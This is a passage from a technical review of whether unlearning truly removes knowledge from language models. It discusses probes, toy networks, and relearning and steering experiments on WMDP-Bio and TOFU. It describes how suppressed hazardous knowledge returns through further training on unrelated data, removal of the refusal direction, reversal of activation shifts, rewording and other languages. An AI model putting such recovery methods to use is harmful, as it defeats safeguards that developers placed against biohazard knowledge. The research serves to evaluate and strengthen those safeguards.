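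How readable the knowledge is also depends on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, PIR could not read the right answer in the early layers, read it best at layer 24 of 43, and could barely read it by the end. Reisizadeh and colleagues show mathematically how a layer can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Suppose that moving the last layer's activation in some direction v adds the same amount to every token's score. If that amount is 3, tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would then have scores of 5, 4 and 3. Their probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. A probe could read anything stored along v, but that information would never affect the model's answers. This proves that information can be hidden this way, but not that unlearning hides it like this.

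Researchers who pick the best result from many layers also need to allow for luck. In one of their tests, Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to find. When they took the best layer and allowed the probe to swap its two labels, they still reached 93% or more in one of every twenty shuffles.

The unlearning method probably explains most of PIR's failure to find residual knowledge. Gradient ascent works on the output probabilities, and Peleg and colleagues found that it could reduce a Llama-3-8B model's overlap with the correct answers to zero while leaving its activation pattern almost unchanged. RMU works directly on the activations. If its training succeeded perfectly, every token about the forbidden topic would have the same activation at the chosen layer, and no probe could tell one option from another there. PIR would then find nothing, even if the later layers,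 which Li and colleagues' version of RMU leaves unchanged, still held the answer in their weights.

### What a positive and a negative result can show

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested probes on models for which it was known in advance whether the knowledge remained. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget the cities of 48. A reference model was trained only on the other 60 people. Unusually, Kaleem also built a set of models in which the knowledge was certain to remain. These were unlearned with NPO while their lower layers were frozen, so the activations in those layers stayed exactly as they were before unlearning.

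Kaleem measured how well different tests distinguish these suppressed models from the reference, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Ordinary and paraphrased questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58, so from their answers alone the suppressed models looked as if they had never learned the facts. Linear probes that predicted the birth city from the activations scored between 0.81 and 0.91 on people who were not in the probes' training data.

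If a probe reads a fact better from the unlearned model than the same probe, trained the same way, does from the never-trained reference, that is strong evidence that the fact has not been removed. It does not show that a prompt can bring the fact out, or that the model uses what the probe reads. Without a reference, researchers have to rule out other explanations one at a time, for instance with a classifier that sees only the text of the question, a pair of unmemorised paraphrases, or a model with random weights. Matching the original model's probe accuracy, as in the Harry Potter and code studies, is not enough by itself to show that the knowledge remains.

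A negative result shows much less than a positive one. The same probes found almost nothing in models that Kaleem unlearned in the usual way, without frozen layers. In Qwen3, they were right for 11% to 17% of the forgotten people after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the reference. But with further training, the unlearned models recovered the facts faster than the reference learned them, so something had remained. The models are small, each fact is a single word, and NPO met Kaleem's limit on general damage in Qwen3 mostly after Kaleem relaxed it. Still, one such case shows that a probe can pass a proper check on suppressed knowledge and then miss another kind of remaining knowledge.

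A very low score can also be mistaken for removal. Rupa and Andy trained a model to shrink the signal that their probe read, and the probe's accuracy fell below 50%. Swapping the labels of a probe that is wrong 90% of the time on a two-way choice makes it right 90% of the time, so the information is still there. Rupa and Andy therefore report the higher of accuracy and 1 minus accuracy. Kaleem found something similar by converting Qwen3's middle-layer activations directly into token probabilities. After NPO, the correct city tended to be less likely than in the reference, and there is no reason to expect this from a model that had never learned the person's birth city.

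A probe that finds nothing therefore supports a claim of removal only if the same probe can find knowledge that is known to be hidden, and if its score on the unlearned model matches, rather than falls below, its score on a model never trained on that knowledge. Even then, the result rules out only information in a form the probe can read at the layers tested. PIR meets the first condition for several kinds of hiding, but it has no never-trained reference model for hazardous biology. Its result on Gemma-2-9B makes it unlikely that RMU left the answers readable in the way that the password-locked model did, but does not establish whether RMU removed them or made them inaccessible.

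## Small networks in which suppression can be traced exactly

Nobody knows exactly which weights in a large language model hold a given fact, so when a probe finds nothing, researchers cannot check that result against a known answer. They can do so in a tiny network trained on data they invented, because they can calculate how a piece of information passes from input to output and see what unlearning did to it.

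### Superposition with simple numbers

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. It works when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present, because two features then seldom interfere with each other. In some of their networks, two features pointed in exactly opposite directions.

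Suppose a network has to pass four features, A to D, through a hidden vector of only two numbers. It gives A the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (−1, 0), while C and D share the other axis in the same way. If A is present with strength $x_A$ and B with strength $x_B$, the first hidden number is $h=x_A-x_B$. To report B, the network computes a score and replaces negative values with zero:

$$\text{output}_B=\max(0,\,-h+b)$$

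Here b is B's bias, a constant that starts at 0. The network computes its output for A in the same way, from +h. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, keeps A and B from disturbing each other's outputs.

Now someone silences B by lowering its bias to −1:

| Input | h | Output with bias 0 | Score with bias −1 | Output with bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B, strength 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
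| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Only A, strength 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |

B's output is now zero for every strength up to 1, while A's output and the hidden number h haven't changed. B's score is still highest when B is present, and setting the bias back to 0 restores B's output. Setting the weight on h to zero also suppresses B's output and leaves h unchanged, but B's score then no longer depends on h, so restoring the old bias alone would not bring the output back.

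Sharing an axis loses information even before unlearning. A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3 gives h = 0.3, the same as A alone at 0.3, so no readout can distinguish these inputs.

### The limits of linear removal

Instead of silencing B's output, one could delete its direction from the hidden vector. In the example this means setting h to zero, which deletes A as well. *Hidden not Deleted* works out the cost at other angles. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so that ρ = −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are at right angles. Simply projecting out B's direction leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of A's squared length. A more careful linear map P can delete B and keep A whole, but only by stretching some other vectors:

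$$\lVert P\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The smallest possible stretch is 1.15 at ρ = −0.5, 2.3 at ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = −0.99, and no linear map can do it at ρ = −1.

The experiments used networks that compress 16 features into four hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In 30 networks that represented features A and B in opposite directions, deleting B's direction raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, higher than the error of about 0.041 from always reporting A as absent. Erasing B with LEACE, a standard method for removing a concept from activations, raised the error on A to 0.044. Training the readout to suppress B left it at 0.020. All three interventions reduced detection of B to chance.

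### Bringing B back with one number

To suppress B, the researchers continued training with a penalty on the size of its output:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(\hat x_i-x_i)^2+\hat x_B^2\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the true strength of feature i and $\hat x_i$ the reported one. This loss asks only for small outputs. Shrinking a well-trained readout for B to 1/17 of its size would satisfy it best and keep the ranking of inputs intact, but in practice training pushed nearly all of B's scores below the cut-off.

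The researchers had frozen the encoder, the part that computes the hidden vector, so B's representation had to survive. They then tested which changes to the readout would make the network detect B again. They measured how often an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across 100 networks in which A and B had opposite directions, this rate was 0.505 after suppression. Restoring B's bias alone to a saved earlier value raised it to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The rate after repair was almost as high (0.811) when the directions of A and B had started at right angles, so hiding a feature this way doesn't require a shared axis.

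A second repair takes the absolute value of B's score, which would turn the scores in the table above into 0.2, 1 and 1.8. B's output rises, but most when only A is present. In all 100 networks, this repair always ranked A-only inputs above B-only ones. Someone who tested it only on inputs with B alone would have mistaken the higher output for recovery.

Suppression had therefore made B inaccessible without removing it. Repairing the bias requires a copy of the network from before suppression, and how well the repair works depends on the network's design. With one more trainable layer in the readout, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, suppression cut the typical output to about a twentieth of its original size, but the output was still informative, and detection stayed at 0.851.

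### When the representation can change

Letting the encoder train as well changed the results. B's direction in the hidden space shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). A linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511. These tests no longer detected B, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still did, at 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise to the hidden vector was enough to lower the tree probe's score to 0.502.

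B's direction shrank mainly because of the part of the training meant to preserve other features, not because of B's own penalty. Starting again from the suppressed networks, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the direction stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's output shortened it to 0.176.

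Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives the reason:

$$L_R(v)=L_R(0)+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

$L_R$ is the error on the other outputs, v is B's direction, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly a push along v disturbs the other outputs. B was statistically independent of the other features, so it only added noise to their outputs, and training reduced that noise. Facts in text often help to predict one another. The derivation fails if B helps to predict the other features in this way, because keeping part of B can then reduce $L_R$.

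### Erasing a logical clause

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks whose knowledge can be read from the weights. They trained two-layer networks to determine whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a logical formula. The formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true. A typical formula has four clauses of four variables each, and one clause might require variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true.

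*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) showed why such networks are readable. A neuron can check whether two variables are both true by computing max(0, x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. Trained networks do something similar with a small group of neurons for each clause, while other neurons suppress false alarms. The neurons in each group have clearly positive first-layer weights on their clause's variables.

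Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as one piece of knowledge and erased it with gradient ascent, a task vector or distillation. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original. For distillation, they trained a new network with random starting weights to imitate the old one without examples of the target clause. They chose the settings so that the network never detected the target clause but still detected the others. Then they trained the networks for up to 60 more rounds and counted the rounds each needed to detect the clause 80% of the time.

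| Method | Distance from original weights | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on other clauses only | Trained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% never) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never) | 10 |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | never | never |

The distance is 0 if the clause's weights still point in the same direction and 1 if the old and new directions are at right angles. Gradient ascent had suppressed the clause while barely changing its weight pattern. When clauses shared variables, the clause came back more easily. Training on other clauses alone restored it in every task-vector network and in 83% of the gradient-ascent networks.

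A distance near 1 does not prove removal, since two networks trained on the same formula from different random starts may use different neurons for the same clause and so could also be far apart. The slower return after distillation is better evidence. A distilled network comes close to a never-trained reference, even though it learned from a network that knew the clause. Oddly, training on all clauses, including the target, never brought the target back. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network's encoding leaves little room for another clause.

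The 80% criterion counts only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to output "true" for every input would pass. The absolute-value repair exposed the same weakness. Kodama and colleagues also measured false alarms but do not report them alongside the recovery times.

### Why training on other material brings knowledge back

Small random changes might be enough to undo such a slight edit, or training might reverse it systematically. To decide between these explanations, Kodama and colleagues took the change d in a clause's weights during recovery and computed the share of it that lies along the same line as the change during erasure, $\lVert d^{\parallel}\rVert/\lVert d\rVert$. After training on unrelated clauses, this share averaged between 0.98 and 1.00 for the target clause. A random change to four weights would average about 0.42.

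This result rules out random drift, but it's weaker evidence that training restores the old encoding. The ratio has no sign, so it is the same whether the weights move back toward the old encoding or further away from it. And since the variables in a clause play identical roles, almost any training would tend to move their weights up or down together, which would put both changes on the same line anyway.

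The mechanism is easier to see in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store one vector for each entity (a person, place or thing) and one for each relation, and score a fact by how well its vectors fit together. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found that unlearning methods make a model forget a fact by moving the vectors of its entities, which also damages true facts about the same entities. Ordinary training on those true facts moves the vectors back, which restores the forgotten fact. Because facts in a graph can be predicted from one another, even a model retrained without the forgotten facts regains some of them. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave this reference model the same further training and counted only recovery beyond the reference's. In one test, an unlearned model at first ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as the reference did. After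 further training, its recovery beyond the reference's was about as large as its original loss.

Forgotten items can also return together because one mechanism suppresses them all. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 145 weights to recognise clusters of points on a plane, then to forget two groups of them. Accuracy on the first group fell to 0.02, but relearning only the second group raised it to 0.93. Accuracy recovered more when the groups overlapped more. When Qian and colleagues unlearned the first group separately before unlearning both, relearning the second raised accuracy on the first only to 0.30, as one would expect if each group now had its own inhibitor.

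### What carries over to language models

Superposition also occurs in larger models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found it in strong form in four families of open language models. Deleting one fact's direction in such a model therefore risks damaging other facts, though with thousands of dimensions most directions overlap only slightly. Exactly opposite directions are a special case. Even in the small networks of *Hidden not Deleted*, they emerged in only 5% of runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 48% when the data never contained both together.

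Unlearning also adds suppression over surviving knowledge in larger models. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Erase or Hide?* that in 3-billion-parameter models, the contributions supporting a forgotten fact largely remained after unlearning, while opposing ones grew. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter transformer entirely on invented facts, in which a subject's first attribute always matched its second. They then retrained all the weights to give the same answer for every subject's first attribute. The second attribute stayed almost entirely correct, so the original first attribute could still be inferred from it. More of the second attribute was lost when updates were restricted to fewer degrees of freedom.

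Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, took a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The bilingual model came to match those outputs almost perfectly, but it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model trained from random weights on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. In large models, however, distance from the original weights is not a reliable guide. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that it matters more whether the change falls on weights important to the forget set and spares those important to the retain set.

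The one-number repair depends on the network being simple, and nobody has shown that a single bias hides a fact in a language model. *Hidden not Deleted* reports a test on a small transformer, where raising the bias of a suppressed token raised its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always makes it more likely, whether or not the model retains anything about it. *Suppression or Deletion* tests image classifiers by copying the original model's features for a forgotten class into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then recognizes the class, its later layers can still use those features. But the copied features bring information with them, so the test does not show that the unlearned model had kept that information.

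A small network also complicates the idea that unlearning only has to take something away. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, designed data with two clues to the right answer. One is a simple shortcut that always works. The other is a pattern that points the right way in the retained examples and the wrong way in the forgotten ones. If 1% of the examples are to be forgotten, the pattern is 99 times as strong in those, so over the full data it cancels out:

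$$0.99\times 0.01-0.01\times 0.99=0$$

A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut, while one trained without the forgotten 1% comes to rely on the pattern instead. Dolgova and colleagues proved that training on random labels for the forgotten examples never reaches the retrained network's balance of features, and that gradient ascent can take nearly as long as retraining. A model could therefore lose everything it learned from the forget set and still differ from a reference model never trained on that set, because it lacks something the reference learned.

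## Whether removed knowledge returns under prompting, inference or further training

In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, training on other clauses often brought back a clause that unlearning had silenced. Deeb and Roger had already run a similar test on language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked about the rest. If the retraining facts give no clues about the rest, any accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights.

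### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger explain removal with the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Had it been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After perfect unlearning that difference should be gone, so that nobody could tell from the weights which year is correct. If Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, the condition is

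$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, as in Goel and colleagues' audit. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy as a stand-in. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, make the model unlearn both, retrain it on T and test it on V. Ordinary relearning tests retrain a model on the same facts they test, so they need a reference model that was never originally trained on those facts to show how much the retraining itself taught. Testing on V largely avoids this problem because the facts in V are independent of those in T.

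The facts came from four sources: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, WMDP questions, and random birth years for invented people. Removing questions with overlapping content cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785. Llama 3 8B unlearned the facts from plain sentences, while retraining used 628 multiple-choice questions (T) and testing used 157 (V). The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers.

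$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

The rate was above 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. This figure slightly overstates how much information remained, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 70% on V and the unlearned one 62%, the rate is 89%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model is 37 points above chance and the original 45, which gives 82%. A model that had lost all the information would still have a rate of 36%. Deeb and Roger also chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on V. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the information was still there.

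Two controls support it. The first was an ordinary copy of the model, which had never learned the invented people's birth years. After the same training on T, it reached at most 31.2% on V, so learning some birth years hardly helps with the others. For the second, Deeb and Roger ensured that the knowledge would survive unlearning. They taught a model the birth years with the upper half of its layers frozen, then froze the lower half and unlearned. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 32%, and retraining raised it to 92%.

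A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts if a model suppresses each one in a different place, and separate inhibitors did reduce recovery in Qian and colleagues' small classifier. A low rate could also result from general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, in which the RMU version regained 27 percentage points on WMDP and an RMU variant regained 30. Some versions regained little because they had hardly unlearned anything, and others because their general behaviour had collapsed.

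How much a model can regain also depends on how much it unlearned. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods when their accuracy on the forget set is equal. In Deeb and Roger's test, its own method then left lower accuracy on the held-out facts than the other methods did, on both data sets compared. Recovery near 90% is not inevitable, but lower recovery could mean either that the knowledge was better hidden or that more of it was removed.

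*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on sentences in the same format as the forgotten text, but about different people or things, restored forgotten answers, while retraining on text about the same people in a different format did not. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, T and V also share a format. Retraining may therefore revive a suppressed way of answering a certain kind of question, which the model can then use for every fact it still holds.

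On TOFU, researchers can compare relearning in an unlearned model with relearning in a model retrained without the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training rapidly regained the forgotten answers when trained on them again. The paper's own method slowed relearning but did not match the retrained model.

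### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on facts of the same kind as the missing ones. In August 2026, a researcher used less closely related material, retraining six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Other groups had unlearned these versions on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 73.2%. In the table, ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later training, and GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

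| Method | WMDP-Bio before maths | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before maths | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

After further training on school mathematics, the RMU model regained 92% of what it had lost, while its general knowledge declined slightly. School mathematics contains no virology, so the information must have remained in the weights.

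The other rows are less clear. GradDiff's two scores rose together from about chance level, which suggests that the training repaired a broken model's general ability to answer questions. The NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their gains reflect only which answer letter they favour. Shortcuts can also raise scores on this test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that knew little biology could reach the NPO rows' 44% or 49% with a few such habits, but it could hardly reach RMU's 69.5%.

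IDK+AP, the refusal-tuning method, regained the least, but this is weak evidence of removal because the model also scored low on MMLU and may simply be damaged. Gu and colleagues' IDK+AP model, by contrast, had kept nearly all of its multiple-choice accuracy.

The same researcher tested whether the models still had the knowledge but were refusing to use it. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model declines a harmful request, and removing it makes the model comply. Only the version with RMU and ILU had a direction that cleanly controlled refusals. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but accuracy on WMDP-Bio did not improve, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. The kind of refusal that harmful requests trigger therefore does not explain that model's lost accuracy, though a model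 might have a separate mechanism for saying that it lacks a fact. In the other five, the direction only partly controlled refusals, the model had stopped refusing, or the model was too damaged to test.

Another intervention did restore answers. Unlearning shifts a model's activations on the forgotten subject, and when the researcher removed the direction of that shift, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9% in the RMU model and from 34.3% to 57.9% in the version with ILU. These scores come from comparing the probabilities of four options, so the researcher also had the models write out answers to questions they now got right. The reasoning supported the correct option in 40% of the RMU model's answers and 47% of those from the version with ILU. The remaining answers gave no support or contradicted the choice.

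On questions that each model had answered correctly throughout, which are a fair baseline, the reasoning supported 63% and 60% of the answers. Much of the incoherence is therefore general to the unlearned models. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of its answers. The samples were small, apparently 30 answers per group, since all of these percentages fit that size, and the difference between 40% and 63% could then be chance. Still, the results suggest that the jump in multiple-choice accuracy overstates how much usable knowledge came back.

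### Models that never read the material

None of these six models has a reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues built the nearest substitute. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The filter searched for terms typical of the WMDP-Bio forget set and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The "weak filter" version used a classifier to restore harmless documents during the last stage of training.

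The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, and the two filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%. On the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones 34.7% and 33.9%. Filters miss some documents, so part of the filtered models' scores may reflect real hazardous knowledge. But a model trained on little of the material still scores well above the usual target of 25%. An RMU model that scores 28% therefore probably does worse than it would have if it had never been trained on the material.

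The filtered models also responded differently to further training. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on Wikipedia text, their scores on hazardous biology did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit-breaking, a method akin to RMU, in a model trained on unfiltered data. Since the text had not taught the filtered models any hazardous biology, it had revived knowledge that circuit-breaking had only suppressed.

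Practice with the question format explains little of such gains. After training on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, with hazardous biology filtered out, the weakly filtered model rose from 33.87% to 35.83% and the unfiltered one from 43.55% to 45.62%. These gains of about two points are far smaller than the 41 points the RMU model gained from training on mathematics. The comparison is loose, because the models, the training texts and the selection of questions all differ, and O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had less knowledge to lose.

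Training the filtered models on the removed subject also had a limited effect. They resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues then put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models used it and did well, as expected of models that only lack facts. Circuit-breaking made models worse at this task. A model that cannot use an answer given in its prompt has trouble processing the subject, whether or not it retains the facts. Running the same test on RMU models would help distinguish missing knowledge from impaired processing.

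### Prompts, languages and steering

Some knowledge returns with the weights unchanged. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured which words of a question a model relies on. They took out one token $x_i$ at a time and recorded how much less likely the answer y became:

$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},y)$$

where LP is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. One question concerned the pay rise that nurses in Scotland accepted in 2023. Before unlearning, the model answered 6.5% and relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". Afterwards it answered 7% and relied on them less. Such shifts were more common for forgotten answers than for retained ones. They may be a result of the forgetting and not its cause, since the second measurement explains a different, wrong answer.

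The researchers next reworded the questions to draw the model's attention back to the words it had used before. On average across six unlearning methods, this restored 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 30.7% about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% on WMDP. Sampling several answers to the original question restored only 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%, respectively. By the definition used here, the restored facts had only been withheld.

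The WMDP figure deserves the least weight because Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried several rewordings of each question, and with four options, three independent guesses include the right one 58% of the time. Correct guesses are much rarer when the model has to write the answer itself. For RMU, the rewordings restored 63.4% of the answers on WMDP but only 9.5% on news and 14.3% on the books, so the evidence for withheld knowledge is thin on news and the books. Longer unlearning made some methods more resistant but also led to more nonsensical answers.

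Asking in another language can also reveal knowledge that unlearning left behind, as Russian questions did with the Harry Potter model. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) studied this effect systematically in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained a model on its fictional authors in one language, and then made it forget two of them in the same or another language. A Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned the facts in English fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100 on English questions after unlearning in English, but still scored about 76 after unlearning in German.

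The transfer also depends on direction. English unlearning lowered the score of a model taught in German by 41 points, more than twice the drop that German unlearning caused in the model taught in English. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) likewise found that unlearning mostly stays within the language where developers apply it. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) summarizes this literature as showing that forgetting is often incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

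Xiang and colleagues then looked for a common mechanism. They unlearned some of the other authors in a separate copy of the model, measured how this shifted its activations on English questions, and reversed that shift in the first unlearned model. This restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2-9B. It also restored part of the lost performance in the other languages. Because the shift came from unlearning different authors, reversing it could not supply the missing facts. Random shifts of the same size helped much less.

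These results are best cases, because the researchers tuned the strength of the shift on the forgotten facts. Their main unlearning method trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, so the direction may largely represent abstention in that case. But they saw the same pattern after gradient ascent and NPO, which do not train abstention. Apparently one shared shift suppressed many separate facts, much as one inhibitor did in Qian and colleagues' small classifier. The researchers changed activations directly, so their results do not show that a user could recover the facts by prompting.

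Comparisons of the activations also suggest suppression, because unlearning changed the later layers and left the early and middle ones mostly as they were. Xiang and colleagues add that the unlearned model did not return to the state of the base model, which had never seen TOFU, and take this as a sign of suppression. That argument is weaker, because a model fine-tuned only on the other 198 authors would also differ from the base model.

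### Facts rebuilt from other facts

A model can also lose a fact but still know enough to infer it. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with a different paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues, gives Mount Fuji as an example. A model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

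Researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unlearn 200 facts from an encyclopedic database, then asked each model about related facts and collected those it was confident of. Another language model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these related facts implied the unlearned one. Counting such inferences lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, compared with asking only about the unlearned fact.

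One of the 200 facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning greatly reduced the model's confidence in this fact. The model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and linked that company to the building as its owner, so the judge inferred that the firm was the architect. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an owner may employ many architects. Some of what the method counts as surviving knowledge rests on similar guesses.

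In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to unlearn the supporting facts as well, using the larger models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. In their example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents. On Gemma, NPO with a retain loss scored 0.387 out of 1 for unlearning when it targeted only the facts themselves, and 0.999 when it targeted all the support they had found. But the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answers stayed the same fell from 93% to 20%. Choosing just enough supporting facts to break every known chain gave an unlearning score of 0.583 and kept answers the same on 84% of neighbouring facts. The unlearning score measures lost confidence in the supporting facts, so it is bound to rise when training targets them.

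Inferring a removed fact in this way is different from remembering it. A model that had never read that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but had read who their parents are, could draw the same conclusion. Bogen and colleagues made the same point about Spiderman. Inferring the fact therefore does not show that removal failed in the strict sense. The inference does matter if the aim is to keep the fact from users, since they can draw the conclusion even if the model doesn't.

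### Silent probes and fast relearning

Li and colleagues' linear probe and Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition found little of the removed knowledge in models after RMU. Yet Deeb and Roger restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Deeb and Roger also note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though other researchers have drawn the knowledge out with carefully written prompts.

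Both results can be right, because a probe reads activations and retraining changes weights. RMU scrambles the activations but leaves the later layers' weights alone, so when asked about removed knowledge, the model never computes the answer and a probe can't find it. If further training, even on mathematics, weakens the scrambling, the later layers receive their usual input again and their old weights produce the answer without relearning it. This explanation follows from RMU's loss and fits the small networks, but none of these experiments traced it through a large model.

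Slow relearning can also reflect strong suppression of knowledge that is still intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies a small network that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences that used only some of its rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the more steps the network needed to recover the deleted rules, because training kept making those rules less probable and so left more suppression to undo. The slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the representation almost perfectly. The paper also times a network that starts from random weights, which is an easier standard than a network that was never trained on the deleted rules but already knows the retained ones.

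In this report, a fact counts as withheld if it returns after a change of wording or language, and as inaccessible if it returns only after steering or after training on other material. Most of what RMU suppresses seems to be inaccessible. A single model may hold facts of both kinds. If a probe finds nothing, the fact could be either inaccessible or removed. Relearning can distinguish the two when a never-trained reference model gets the same training, as in Kaleem's experiment.

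That comparison is now possible for hazardous biology because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, which share an architecture and had nearly the same training. Researchers could apply RMU to the unfiltered model, give the resulting model and a filtered model the same unrelated training, and test whether only the RMU model improves at hazardous biology.

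## Detecting from outside that a model has been unlearned

Unlearning might leave a trace in a model whether or not the model retains the targeted facts. Suppose a model has completely lost Carmen Montenegro's genre, but the procedure also made its answers about cookery slightly shorter. The shorter answers contain no information about her genre, yet an observer could tell from them that someone had altered the model. They would be a trace of alteration, not residual knowledge. A model can also have residual knowledge without such a trace, for instance if a filter blocks its answers but leaves its weights unchanged. Rupa and Andy make the same distinction when they say that their probe tests for a specific passage and not for whether a model was unlearned at all.

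### Classifying answers to unrelated questions

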